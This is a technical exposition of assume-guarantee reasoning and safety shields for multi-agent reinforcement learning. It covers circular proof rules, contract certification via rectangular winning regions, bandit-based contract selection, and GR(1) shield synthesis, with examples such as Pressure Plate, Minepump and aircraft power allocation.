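A sound rule can still fail to prove true properties. Namjoshi and Trefler show this with two processes that juggle tokens. Each process has a left hand and a right hand, and all four hands start with a token. At every step, each process passes the token in its left hand to its right hand, and throws the one in its right hand to the other process's left hand. Both left hands therefore always hold a token. But suppose each process promises only "my left hand always holds a token". Whether the first process's left hand holds a token next depends on the second process's right hand, and neither promise mentions right hands. The proof step from t to t+1 therefore fails, and no choice of order in McMillan's rule helps.

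Once each process also promises to keep a token in its right hand, the proof goes through. Namjoshi and Trefler build such auxiliary promises into a new rule. To show that g₁ and g₂ always hold, one chooses auxiliary properties h₁ and h₂ and checks each process separately:

- If g₂ and h₂ have held at all earlier steps, the first process ensures h₁ now, and also g₁ provided that h₂ holds now.
- If g₁ and h₁ have held at all earlier steps, the second process ensures h₂ now, and also g₂ provided that h₁ holds now.

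At each step, h₁ and h₂ come first, and g₁ and g₂ follow from them. The rule is sound, and it is complete in the sense that suitable h₁ and h₂ exist whenever g₁ and g₂ always hold. As long as every outside assumption involves only variables that the two processes share, h₁ and h₂ need to mention only those variables. However, the completeness proof uses as h₁ a description of everything the first process can do to the shared variables, so suitable promises may be long and hard to find.

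Namjoshi and Trefler first published this rule in 2000. Maier's impossibility result, proved in 2003 in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, seems to contradict it, but the two results use different notions of completeness. Maier starts from the unsound rule at the beginning of this section and asks whether a side condition could make it sound without excluding any case in which the conclusion is true.

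In Maier's very general setting, systems and properties are elements of one ordered set. The relation s ≤ p means that system s satisfies property p, and s₁ ∧ s₂ is the composition of two systems or the conjunction of two properties. A rule consists of premises, a conclusion and a side condition, and it is circular if the premises alone don't imply the conclusion. It is compositional if no premise contains the composition s₁ ∧ s₂ and the side condition combines finitely many tests, each of which involves only one of the systems (along with the properties) and has finitely many possible results. It is complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion do. By Maier's theorem, no compositional circular rule is both sound and complete if the ordered set contains a fork of infinite width. Such a fork is an infinite set of elements in which every two different elements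 have the same composition, which is also in the set. The usual models of systems as sets of runs contain such forks whenever at least two different events can occur.

For the basic rule with two promises, take an infinite sequence of systems x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each of which allows some agreed behaviour x₀ plus extra behaviour that none of the others allow. Let both promises be "the behaviour stays within x₀". The premises then hold for every pair of systems. The conclusion holds for two different systems, because only x₀ remains when they run together, but it fails for two copies of the same system, which can both follow their extra behaviour. A sound and complete side condition must therefore accept every pair of different systems and reject every pair of equal ones. But the tests on the first system have only finitely many possible results, so they must give the same results for two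 different systems, say x₁ and x₂. The side condition then can't distinguish (x₁, x₂), which it must accept, from (x₂, x₂), which it must reject.

Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is consistent with this because it lets the user introduce new promises, whereas Maier's notion of completeness takes the promises as given. Maier points out that a sound compositional circular rule must use auxiliary promises if it can prove every true conclusion, so the checks get smaller but the search for a proof gets harder. For shields, this means that the obligations in a contract often have to cover more than the global requirement does. In the chemical plant, the promise that the upstream units never run dry was one such addition.

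Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a proof with mutual reliance into one with ordered reliance, and vice versa. The first component guarantees, without any assumption, that its property will hold one step longer than the second component's. The second component then relies on this guarantee. In verification, mutual reliance is therefore mainly a convenience. The conversion is harder in the shielding method of Brorholt and colleagues, where a guarantee is a set of states. A "one step longer" guarantee depends on the history of the run, so the state would also have to record whether any component has violated its property yet.

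### Winning by making the assumption false

In synthesis, the components are not finished yet, and an algorithm searches for any strategy that satisfies the specification. If the specification is "assumption implies guarantee", it is true on every run where the assumption is false, so a strategy can satisfy it by making the assumption false.

Suppose a truck and a car drive towards each other, and each has a contract to stay in its lane if the other does. The truck could swerve into the car's lane and force the car to swerve too. Over the whole run, the truck's assumption that the car stays in its lane is false, so "assumption implies guarantee" is true and the algorithm counts the run as a success.

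The one-step-longer condition excludes this strategy, because the truck broke its promise while its assumption still held. Abadi and Lamport used plain implication in earlier work, then switched to the stronger form. They argue that both forms allow the same implementations, because a system that doesn't control its environment could exploit the weaker form only by predicting that the environment will break the assumption. But agents that share a road or a factory floor can often force each other to break assumptions, so the choice of form matters here.

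The stronger condition doesn't help with liveness. In *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) consider contracts between two players in which each player's guarantee implies the other's assumption, and each player has a strategy that achieves its guarantee and its own goal whenever its assumption holds. They note that these conditions are not enough for general temporal properties, even in verification. For example, each of the two copiers can use the strategy "wait for a 1, then copy it", which achieves "eventually 1" whenever the other player does, but if both use it, neither ever outputs a 1.

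A player can also break a liveness assumption deliberately. In a factory example from Anand and colleagues, one robot must repeatedly collect raw material from a cell, so it needs to assume that the other robot will keep leaving that cell. If the cell had only one exit, the first robot could block it while the other was inside. The assumption would then be false, so the first robot would satisfy its specification without ever collecting anything.

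One could restrict contracts to safety properties, but this makes some solvable problems unsolvable. Anand and colleagues instead require each player to achieve its guarantee unconditionally and let it rely on the assumption only to achieve its own goal. Synthesis from GR(1) specifications, where assumptions are often liveness properties, has its own remedies.

### Shields that choose at the same moment

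When a shield computes an agent's mask (its list of allowed actions), it may assume, as the induction hypothesis, that all agents have met their obligations so far. The other agents' current choices are harder to handle because all agents choose at the same time.

Suppose both agents at the junction promise "never (1,1)". If each shield lets its agent pick 1 on the assumption that the other agent will prevent (1,1), both lists are {0,1} and the agents can collide. This is the same mistake as in the example of the two components that copy within one step. A single joint action breaks both promises at once, so neither agent breaks its promise first. A mask must therefore not depend on the other agent choosing a compatible action in the same step.

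A mask may assume that the other agent will choose from a particular list only if the other agent really has that list. This condition fails when each agent takes its list from the safe rectangle that favours it, because each list is then safe only against a list that the other agent doesn't have. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the resulting lists together with the obligations.

Promises about the state are easier to combine because actions take a step to have an effect. On the ring road, as in the platoon, each car has to keep a safe gap to the car in front and relies only on the car behind not to hit it. Suppose a crash affects the other gaps only from the next step on. Then a car that nobody has hit through step t can keep its gap safe through step t+1, as the repaired rule requires. If all the cars start with enough distance for their speeds, no car ever hits another, even though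 none has to make the first promise.

This argument requires a common clock, since "through step t" must mean the same thing for every agent. *VACS* (2026) presents a method for shielding agents that reason together by exchanging messages. It builds each shield on the assumption that the other agents obey theirs, and it explicitly limits its guarantees to agents that act in lock-step rounds with a fixed way of breaking ties.

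A shield also must not assume that the other agents can still meet their obligations after its own agent acts. The local model of a car in the middle of the platoon leaves out crashes from behind, so braking hard in front of another car looks harmless in that model. It is also harmless in the platoon, because the follower's shield allows for hard braking. But if the follower's shield had been computed only for gentle braking, a hard stop could leave the follower with no safe action for its shield to allow, and the induction could not continue. Mutual reliance therefore requires, as ordered reliance does, that every agent always has an allowed action.

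## How is a mutual contract certified and split into local shields?

On the ring road and at the junction, the agents can rely on each other only if their masks are compatible and every agent always has an allowed action. Adalat and colleagues check both conditions in a single computation over the whole team before training starts. If a contract passes, they split the result into one mask per agent, and the agents don't need to communicate while they act.

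### Two holders and a runner

One test environment, Pressure Plate, has three agents on a 7-by-4 grid. One agent, the runner, has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. The other two are holders, one for each door. Each door has its own pressure plate and is open only while its holder stands on that plate. In each step, every agent can move in one of four directions or stay put.

The safety requirement is that, until the team reaches the goal, a runner in or beyond a door must have a route back to the near side of that door. A mask for the runner alone could ensure this only by keeping the runner out of both doors, because a holder could step off its plate at any moment and close the door behind the runner. The runner could then never reach the goal.

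The contract gives each agent one obligation:

- Holder 1 never abandons plate 1 before the team reaches the goal.
- Holder 2 never abandons plate 2 before the team reaches the goal.
- The runner keeps the safety requirement itself.

A holder that is still on its way to its plate hasn't abandoned it, so both holders can keep their obligations from the start.

### The certification game

Obligations are formulas in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing runs. They combine basic statements about the current state, such as "plate 1 is pressed", with the operators "always", "in the next step" and "p until q, or p forever". Each agent's obligation can use only the basic statements in that agent's own vocabulary.

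Certification has four steps:

1. Build a monitor for each obligation. This is a finite automaton that reads the run step by step. It enters a bad state, which it never leaves, as soon as no continuation of the run could satisfy the obligation. For "always p", a monitor with one good and one bad state is enough.
2. Combine the monitors with the environment. A product state consists of an environment state and the current state of every monitor. After each joint action, the environment moves to one of its possible successors and all the monitors update.
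3. Solve a safety game on the product states by repeated deletion, as for a single agent:
   - W₀ = all product states
   - Wₖ₊₁ = the product states in which no monitor is in a bad state and some non-empty action rectangle has all its possible successors in Wₖ
4. Check that the obligations together imply the global safety requirement, and that the initial product state has survived the deletions.

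The set that remains after the last deletion is the greatest fixed point of the deletion rule, the largest set that the rule leaves unchanged. Adalat and colleagues call this set the rectangular winning region.

In Pressure Plate, the obligations imply the safety requirement because it is one of them. The initial state survives because all three agents could stay where they are. Certification therefore shows that the team can meet its obligations indefinitely, but not that the runner will ever cross.

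Each product state in the winning region has at least one rectangle whose successors all stay in the region. If there are several, the method picks the one with the most entries across all agents' lists, breaking ties by the number of joint actions and then by a fixed order of the actions. Agent i's mask in that state is its list from the chosen rectangle.

### Why the masks are safe

The soundness proof is another induction over time. The second certification condition ensures that the run starts in the winning region. Suppose it is still there at step t. Each agent picks an action from its own mask, so the joint action lies in the chosen rectangle, and every possible successor is in the winning region. The run therefore never leaves the region, and no monitor enters a bad state. The obligations are safety properties, so they all hold over the whole run. The first certification condition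 then guarantees that the global requirement holds as well.

Formally, each agent assumes that all the other agents meet their obligations. The proof does not need to justify these assumptions one agent at a time, because the rectangle fixes all the lists at once. This also addresses the risk that agents choosing simultaneously will jointly violate their obligations.

### Can each agent work out its own mask?

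The masks depend on the full product state, including things that an agent may not see. To run without communication, each agent must be able to compute its mask from the name of the current contract and its own observations so far. It doesn't need to know the other agents' masks. A holder on its plate can easily compute its mask from its own position, because it has to stay there until the team reaches the goal.

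The certification procedure doesn't check this condition, and the rule for picking rectangles can violate it. Melcer and colleagues, in their work on agents with different observations, describe a case with two states. In the first, two agents must pick the same action, a or b, and in the second they must pick opposite ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. Every safe rectangle is a single joint action, so the lists have equal sizes and the fixed order breaks the tie. It compares agent 1's list first, so agent 1 gets the same action in both states. Agent 2 then needs a different action in each state but can't tell which one it is in. The obligation "agent 2 always picks a" would solve the problem, since agent 1 could then adapt its action to the state.

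Melcer and colleagues use a solver for logical constraints to choose the rectangles so that every agent has an allowed action for every observation it can make. Their method can fail even when a shield exists, which is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable. Adalat and colleagues give each learning agent enough extra information about the product state to recover its mask, so their tests don't show how often the condition would fail without that information.

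### What the promises change

A rectangle may consist of a single joint action, with one entry in each agent's list, so a state has a suitable rectangle exactly when it has a suitable joint action. The deletion rounds therefore remove the same states as they would for a central shield that enforces all the obligations, and the rectangular winning region is the same as that shield's winning region.

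Adding promises to a contract can therefore make it fail but never helps it pass. If the Pressure Plate contract passes, so does one in which the holders promise nothing and only the runner has an obligation. Under ordered reliance, by contrast, an earlier agent's promise can make a later agent's shield possible.

What the promises do affect is the choice of rectangle. Suppose a holder is on its plate, the runner is in front of the open door, and staying put is the only action that keeps the holder on the plate. Two rectangles are then candidates:

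- The holder may do anything and the runner may do anything except enter the door. The lists have 5 + 4 = 9 entries.
- The holder must stay and the runner may do anything. The lists have 1 + 5 = 6 entries.

Without the holder's promise, the method picks the first rectangle whenever this situation comes up, because it is larger, so the runner never gets through. With the promise, the method can't pick the first rectangle, because it contains moves that would break the promise, so the runner may enter.

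The effect is even stronger in another environment, Level-Based Foraging. Two agents have to lift a food item that is too heavy for one of them, and a failed attempt counts as a safety violation. When both stand next to the food, it is safe if both load it or neither does, but not if only one does. Each agent has five actions besides loading, so the rectangle without loading can have ten entries, while the one in which both load has two. If the contract only restates the safety requirement, the method will forbid loading, and the team will be safe but get no reward. This fits Adalat and colleagues' remark that their library for this environment contains safe contracts with poor rewards. They accordingly report the size of the masks as a statistic and choose contracts by the team's reward.

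### Searching for contracts

Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training. They list candidate formulas for each agent up to a fixed depth, combine them into contracts, and test these in a fixed order that favours "always" over "in the next step". The program first checks whether a contract's obligations imply the global requirement, and it builds the monitors and solves the game only if they do. Contracts that pass go into the library.

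In practice, the search only covered statements up to depth two, with basic statements counting as depth one, and "until" was switched off. "Always p" fits within this limit, but "always, if p then q" does not, so conditional promises had to be built into the basic statements. In the warehouse environment RWARE, for example, the statement about yielding is false exactly when an unloaded robot is in the cell directly ahead of a robot with a requested shelf, and is still there after both have moved. A person has to think of such a statement and define it in the model, so the search automates only part of what Brorholt and colleagues called an art.

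Writing an accurate environment model also takes work. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate models for their own shields.

### Choosing a contract during training

Every contract in the library is safe, but some let the team achieve higher returns than others. Adalat and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and tries to find the best one without using too many pulls on the others. Each contract is a machine, and pulling it means training the agents under its masks for a block of five or ten episodes. The payoff y is their average return per episode.

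For each contract C, the selector keeps a count N and a total score S. After every block, it multiplies all counts and scores by 0.95. It then adds 1 to the count of the contract just used and y to its score. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

S/N + β √( log(1 + max{1, ΣN}) / N )

where ΣN is the sum of all the counts. The first term is the contract's recent average payoff. The second is a bonus for contracts with little recent data, and β sets its size. With β = 1, a contract in constant use has a bonus of about 0.4. One that the team tried once, 50 blocks ago, has a bonus of about 6. The selector therefore keeps returning to neglected contracts, which makes sense because the agents may have become good enough to profit from them.

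In Level-Based Foraging, β was set to 0 to avoid repeated trials of contracts with poor rewards. But without the bonus, discounting doesn't change the scores of unused contracts, because N and S shrink by the same factor and their average stays the same. After the first round of trials, the selector keeps choosing the best contract until its average falls below another contract's old score. This favours contracts tried late in the first round, when the agents had trained for longer.

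Switching contracts between episodes is safe because each episode then starts in the winning region of its contract, so the soundness proof applies. Switching mid-episode may be unsafe because the current state might lie outside the new contract's winning region. For example, the new contract might require a holder never to abandon its plate when the holder has already done so. The agents also have to agree on the current contract and may need to share their returns, so they need some communication between blocks during training, but none afterward.

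The safety proof doesn't show that the selector ends up with the best contract, and Adalat and colleagues point out that they have no convergence guarantee. Existing theory doesn't quite fit their setting. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves a bound for this kind of selector when payoff distributions stay constant between abrupt changes, but a contract's payoffs can change in every block because the agents keep learning. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) covers "rested" bandits, in which an option changes only when it is picked, as in some learning processes. That is closer, but training under one contract also changes how well the agents will do under the others.

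### When does the library contain the best behaviour?

A separate theorem shows that the best policy available under a library earns as much team return as the best safe joint policy overall, if some contract in the library allows every action that this best safe policy takes. The theorem assumes that the best safe policy picks a fixed joint action in each state.

Every policy that obeys a certified contract is safe, so none can outperform the best safe policy. The best safe policy obeys one of the contracts in the library, so the library achieves the best safe policy's value.

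Almost all the difficulty is in meeting the condition. Adalat and colleagues give one way to do so: a contract whose masks contain exactly the optimal action in every reachable state. The obligations would then describe the optimal policy, so writing them would more or less require knowing that policy already. A looser contract can also meet the condition, as "agent 2 always waits" does when the best outcome at the junction is for agent 1 to go. But a search limited to depth two is not guaranteed to find such a contract. Even if it does, the agents still have to learn the policy, and the selector still has to settle on that contract.

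### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants in six environments, with three random seeds each and a million steps per run. Two of the variants use contracts. The others include unshielded learners, learners with penalties or constraints for violations, and learners with ordinary shields.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Contracts considered | Certified | Stricter than the requirement |
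|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | keep every gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | no train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no failed attempt to load | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | do not block a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

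In every environment except RWARE, the number of contracts considered is one more than the search limit, so the search probably stopped before running out of candidates.

The last column suggests that the selector had less choice than the library sizes imply. Every certified contract implies the safety requirement, so any contract that isn't stricter than the requirement is equivalent to it. Equivalent contracts differ only in how they word the requirement or divide it among the agents, so they have the same winning region and lead to the same masks. If the counts cover the whole library, the 390 contracts for Level-Based Foraging produce only two different shields. Pressure Plate had only one contract to select.

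In three of the environments, RWARE, Pressure Plate and Connector, no ordinary factorised shield can enforce the global requirement, because each agent's list of allowed actions would have to be safe whatever its teammates do. In Connector, two agents draw paths across a 5 by 5 grid, and one of them has a reserved cell. That agent can't force its teammate to keep off the cell, so it can't protect the reservation by restricting its own actions. In RWARE, a robot carrying a shelf and the robot in its way may have to make compatible moves in the same step, and no single move by the blocking robot is safe against everything the other might do.

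RWARE is the most informative of the three because none of its certified contracts is stricter than the safety requirement. The agents make no additional promises, so the improvement from contract shielding comes entirely from choosing their lists together.

In environments where ordinary factorised shields exist, Adalat and colleagues report that contract shielding earned higher rewards, close to those of a central learner with a central shield. Their evidence is learning curves averaged over three runs, so small differences between methods mean little. In Pressure Plate, the shielded baselines used a substitute rule that keeps the runner out of both doors, so they couldn't complete the task and contract shielding easily beat them.

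### The cost of certifying the whole team

Certification by rectangles uses the joint state space that local synthesis avoids. The game includes joint actions and every combination of environment and monitor states, and the program may have to solve it for thousands of candidate contracts. The agents still run without central control, but they need a central computation beforehand.

The test problems were small. The platoon test had three cars, two of them with a controller, and speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20, which gives about 10,000 whole-number combinations of speeds and gaps. The ten-car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps below 200 metres, has more than 10³⁵. Even for three cars with those ranges, certifying a contract would mean solving a game at least as large as the central one that Brorholt and colleagues gave up on.

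Adalat and colleagues found that contracts added no noticeable training time. On the platoon, one of their contract learners took 0.73 hours per run, compared with 0.77 for the same learner with an ordinary shield. But these figures exclude the time needed to build the library, the step that uses the joint game.

### Is a contract better than a split central shield?

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues split a central shield into local ones. Their method also starts from the joint state space and ends with a rectangle in each state. It always leaves at least one safe joint action, so it should also produce shields for the three environments that have no factorised shield, provided that the agents share the observations it needs. None of the 15 variants uses this method. The experiments therefore show that contracts beat a weaker competitor, namely masks that have to be safe against every teammate.

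Contracts can only be justified by how they select the rectangles, since splitting selects them arbitrarily. One could generate many splits and let a bandit choose among them, but the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of states. A contract selects the rectangles in all these states with a single formula. For example, "Holder 1 never abandons its plate" gives the runner right of way at the first door wherever the other agents are. The search then only has to compare a manageable number of such formulas. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to better teams than a few random splits would.

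## How is a shield built from GR(1) environment assumptions?

Contracts made of safety properties can stop a holder from leaving its plate, but they can't require the runner to reach the goal or let one agent rely on another to eventually move out of its way. GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1) specifications can include such requirements for both an agent and its environment. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard algorithm for synthesis from these specifications.

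### Rules and goals on both sides

A GR(1) specification describes a game between an environment and a system, which here is the agent with its shield. The environment sets some of the variables (the inputs) and the system sets the rest (the outputs). In each round the environment picks its inputs first, and the system picks its outputs after seeing them. Each side has three kinds of formula:

- an initial condition θ, which limits the starting state
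- a transition rule ρ, which limits its next move, given the current state
- goals J₁, J₂ and so on, each of which must hold infinitely often

Let e stand for the environment, with m goals, and s for the system, with n goals. The specification is then

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF J means that J holds infinitely often. The left side contains the assumptions and the right side the guarantees.

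Bloem and colleagues use a lift as an example. The environment controls the call buttons, and its transition rule is that a button stays on until the lift arrives and then goes off. The system controls the lift, which can move at most one floor per step. Each floor has the goal that, infinitely often, its button is off or the lift is there. Because a button stays on until the lift arrives, this goal requires the lift to eventually answer every call.

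### Three nested fixed points

The initial conditions and transition rules determine which moves are legal, so the winner of an infinite play depends only on the goals. The system wins if it meets each of its goals infinitely often, or if the environment meets at least one of its own goals only finitely often.

Suppose first that each side has a single goal. Write force(S) for the set of states from which the system can make sure that the next state is in S, whichever legal input the environment picks. The winning region is then

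W = νZ. μY. νX. (Jˢ ∧ force(Z)) ∨ force(Y) ∨ (¬Jᵉ ∧ force(X))

Here ν stands for a greatest fixed point, computed by starting with all states and deleting some, as in a safety game. μ stands for a least fixed point, computed by starting with no states and adding some.

For example, a robot has to visit a charger infinitely often. The charger is behind a door, and the assumption is that the door is open infinitely often. The three sets then have the following roles:

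- Y contains the states from which the robot can get closer to the charger. It grows in layers, so the robot can only move closer a finite number of times before it arrives.
- X allows the robot to wait while the door is shut. If the door opens, the robot can move to a lower layer of Y. If the door stays shut forever, the environment has broken its assumption and the robot wins anyway.
- Z ensures that after reaching the charger, the robot can still reach it again.

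With several goals, the algorithm computes a set Zⱼ for each system goal:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. (Jⱼˢ ∧ force(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ force(Y) ∨ (¬Jᵢᵉ ∧ force(X))

After the system meets goal j, it pursues goal j+1, and after the last goal it returns to the first. The large "or" allows it to wait for any one of the environment's goals.

For N states, the algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² operations, each of which computes force(S) for a whole set of states. Reusing intermediate results saves a factor of N over a direct implementation of the three nested loops. For full linear temporal logic, checking whether a specification is realizable takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. The classical method turns the formula into an automaton and then makes it deterministic, and each step can cause an exponential blow-up. GR(1) avoids both steps because the user writes the specification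 as a set of small deterministic parts.

N still grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a central shield. GR(1) is also less expressive than full temporal logic. For example, its guarantees can't include several separate conditions of the form "if p happens infinitely often, so does q".

### Which actions does the shield allow?

The algorithm can also produce a finished controller, which follows one particular strategy. A shield uses only the winning region and leaves the choice of strategy to the agent. In state s, it allows action a if, for every input that ρᵉ permits next,

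- the step obeys ρˢ, and
- the new state is in W.

This condition applies when the agent must choose before it knows how the environment will respond. If the agent sees the new inputs first, as in the game of Bloem and colleagues, the shield only has to check those inputs. The game used to compute W must have the same order of moves. For example, a system that has to copy the new input wins if it sees the input first, but has no safe action if it must choose first.

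*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) leaves the second condition implicit. It gives the shield's transition rule as (W ∧ ρᵉ) → ρˢ, which requires a legal step but not one that ends in W. Its proofs rely on the stronger rule (W ∧ ρᵉ) → (ρˢ ∧ W′), where W′ means that the next state is in W. The difference matters if, say, the robot can go through a one-way door that permanently cuts it off from its charger. The step is legal, but the shield must block it.

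As long as the environment obeys ρᵉ, the agent always has an allowed action and obeys ρˢ forever, even if the environment never meets its goals. Those goals help determine which states belong to W, but keeping the run inside W depends only on the transition rules.

The shield gives a weaker guarantee for the system's own goals. Georgescu and colleagues show that the goals remain achievable from every state the agent visits, but note that the shield doesn't enforce them. For example, a lift could stay on the first floor forever while somebody waits on the third. Because the lift could still go up at any time, it never leaves W and the shield never intervenes. A finished controller does send the lift up, because it also uses the layers of Y and keeps moving to lower ones.

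Unlike for safety, there is also no most permissive shield that enforces such a goal. A lift may wait any finite number of steps before it answers a call, but a shield that allowed all of these delays would also allow it to wait forever. Georgescu and colleagues run tests on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. They measure success only by the oxygen rule, because the shield can't enforce the goal of reaching the divers.

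### The Minepump specification

Georgescu and colleagues also test their method on Minepump, a standard synthesis problem about a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must not run when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The inputs are "high water" and "methane", and the output is "pump on". The specification has four formulas:

- Guarantee 1: if the water is high, the pump is on in the next step.
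- Guarantee 2: if there is methane, the pump is off in the next step.
- Assumption 1: if the pump has been on for two steps in a row, the water is not high in the next step.
- Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together.

The resulting mask is short:

| Now | Allowed in the next step |
|---|---|
| methane | pump off |
| high water | pump on |
| neither | pump on or off |

No pump setting satisfies both guarantees in a state with both methane and high water, so such a state is outside W. Without assumption 2, the environment could eventually force the system into such a state from any state, so W would be empty and there would be no shield.

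The last row gives the agent a choice, whereas the finished controller always keeps the pump off when there is neither methane nor high water. A learning agent can use this choice to pump early, while electricity is cheap. In a simulation with changing prices where both assumptions held, a standard deep-learning agent under a shield for both guarantees scored −807 on average, a modest gain of about 5 percent over the finished controller's −850. The shielded agent and the controller always kept both guarantees. The same agent without a shield scored −883 and broke at least one guarantee in almost every episode.

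The original specification has no goals. Georgescu and colleagues add the goal that high water must always eventually go down. They express this with a flag that must be up whenever the water is high and down infinitely often. They call the extended specification unrealizable under the original assumptions, because methane could be present forever, which would prevent the pump from ever running.

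However, that argument only works if the water can be high while there is methane, which assumption 2 rules out. When the water is high, the pump therefore starts in the next step and keeps running while the water stays high. Assumption 1 ensures that the water is no longer high after two steps of pumping, so the goal is realizable under the original assumptions.

The specification becomes unrealizable once high water and methane can occur together, even if guarantee 1 is relaxed to require pumping only when there is no methane. The environment can then keep both present forever. To prevent this, Georgescu and colleagues add the assumption that, infinitely often, there is no methane for two steps in a row. This is exactly long enough for the pump to run for the two consecutive steps that assumption 1 requires.

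### Winning by getting in the way

The pump can't affect the methane, so it can't make this new assumption false. An assumption about another agent is riskier because the system may be able to block that agent, as with the robot at the factory cell with one exit.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the only way between them is through the middle. The robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The obstacle is a second robot, which is assumed to visit the other two corners infinitely often. The obvious solution is for the first robot to wait until the obstacle has passed and then cross.

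The synthesis tool slugs found another such strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot wins without completing its task.

This problem affects shields too, because W includes every state from which the system can win in this way. In another example from Majumdar and colleagues, W contains two states from which the system can't reach its goal, and a shield built from W would let the agent enter them. The result that goals remain achievable therefore also requires that the system can't win by blocking the environment.

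One remedy is strict realizability, which requires the system to obey its transition rule for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. In temporal logic this is G(H ρᵉ → ρˢ), where H means "always so far". It plays the same role as the one-step-longer condition for mutual reliance. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the environment controls x and the system controls y. The environment must keep x at 1 and make x equal to y infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and set y to 0 infinitely often. Under the plain implication, the system can win by always setting y to the opposite of x, which breaks its own rule but also prevents the environment from meeting its goal. Under strict realizability, y has to stay at 1 with x, so no controller exists and the engineer learns that the specification is faulty.

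Strict realizability is built into the GR(1) game, since illegal moves aren't available. But it doesn't help in the maze, because the robot can stand still without breaking any transition rule.

Another approach is to check the assumptions themselves. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced well-separated specifications, in which the system cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed tools that test for this, show how the system could force a violation, and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible. They tested 79 specifications and found that many were not well-separated. In the maze, an engineer could weaken the assumption to "infinitely often, the obstacle is in its corner or the robot is in its way". The robot can't make this false by blocking the obstacle, but it needs a strategy that works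 under the weaker assumption.

Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis algorithm rather than the specification. They require that after every finite part of a play, the environment can still meet its goals in some way. No GR(1) formula can express this, because it concerns the possible continuations of a play, not just the play itself. Their algorithm adds a fourth fixed point inside the other three. The ordinary algorithm lets the system wait in a state if it can prevent the environment's goal from being met. The new algorithm also requires some sequence of moves from that state to progress towards the system's goal. If the system could meet its goals without the environment meeting its own, the method first adds the environment's goals to the system's goals.

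The extra fixed point doesn't change the order of the running time, because the exponent of N is half the number of alternating fixed points, rounded up, which is 2 for both three and four. In the maze, the new algorithm finds the obvious solution. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when they could.

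These two methods produce finished controllers, and a shield built from the new winning region would lose part of the benefit. The shield would keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach its goal. But a robot standing in the obstacle's corner could still leave and reach its goal, so the new region would also include that position, and the shield would let a learning robot stay there forever.

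### GR(1) formulas as interfaces

*Distributed Power Allocation for Vehicle Management Systems* (Ozay, Topcu and Murray, 2011) uses GR(1) formulas as a contract between two power controllers on an aircraft. Controller 1 sets the altitude and distributes power from generator 1 and a battery to the flight controls and the de-icing system. Controller 2 distributes power from generator 2 to the cabin's pressure and temperature controls.

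The specification uses all the parts of GR(1). The assumptions include that the outside temperature changes at a limited rate, that wind gusts die down infinitely often, and that the generators may degrade, but never both at once. The guarantees include that the flight controls always get the power they request, ice never becomes severe, and cabin pressure stays within its limit. The altitude and the cabin temperature must also each return to their nominal values infinitely often.

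Controller 2 can't set the altitude, but it has to deal with the consequences, because cabin pressure control needs more power higher up. Ozay and colleagues therefore treat the altitude as one of controller 2's inputs. They then compare how much generator capacity different arrangements need:

| Arrangement | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| enough for peak demand at all times | 6 | 5 |
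| two controllers, no extra promise | 4 | 4 |
| controller 1 promises low altitude infinitely often | 4 | 3 |
| controller 2 also promises to send power when generator 1 is degraded | 4 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| one central controller | 6 in total | |

The promise in the third row is GF(altitude = 1), where 1 is the second lowest of five levels and 3 is the nominal one. It can help controller 2 only with a goal, because the aircraft may delay its descent past any fixed time. The cabin's only goal is to reach its nominal temperature. With just 3 units, the cabin apparently isn't guaranteed to reach that temperature unless the aircraft sometimes descends and leaves more power for heating. The global specification doesn't require these descents, just as the chemical plant's didn't require stock in the upstream tanks.

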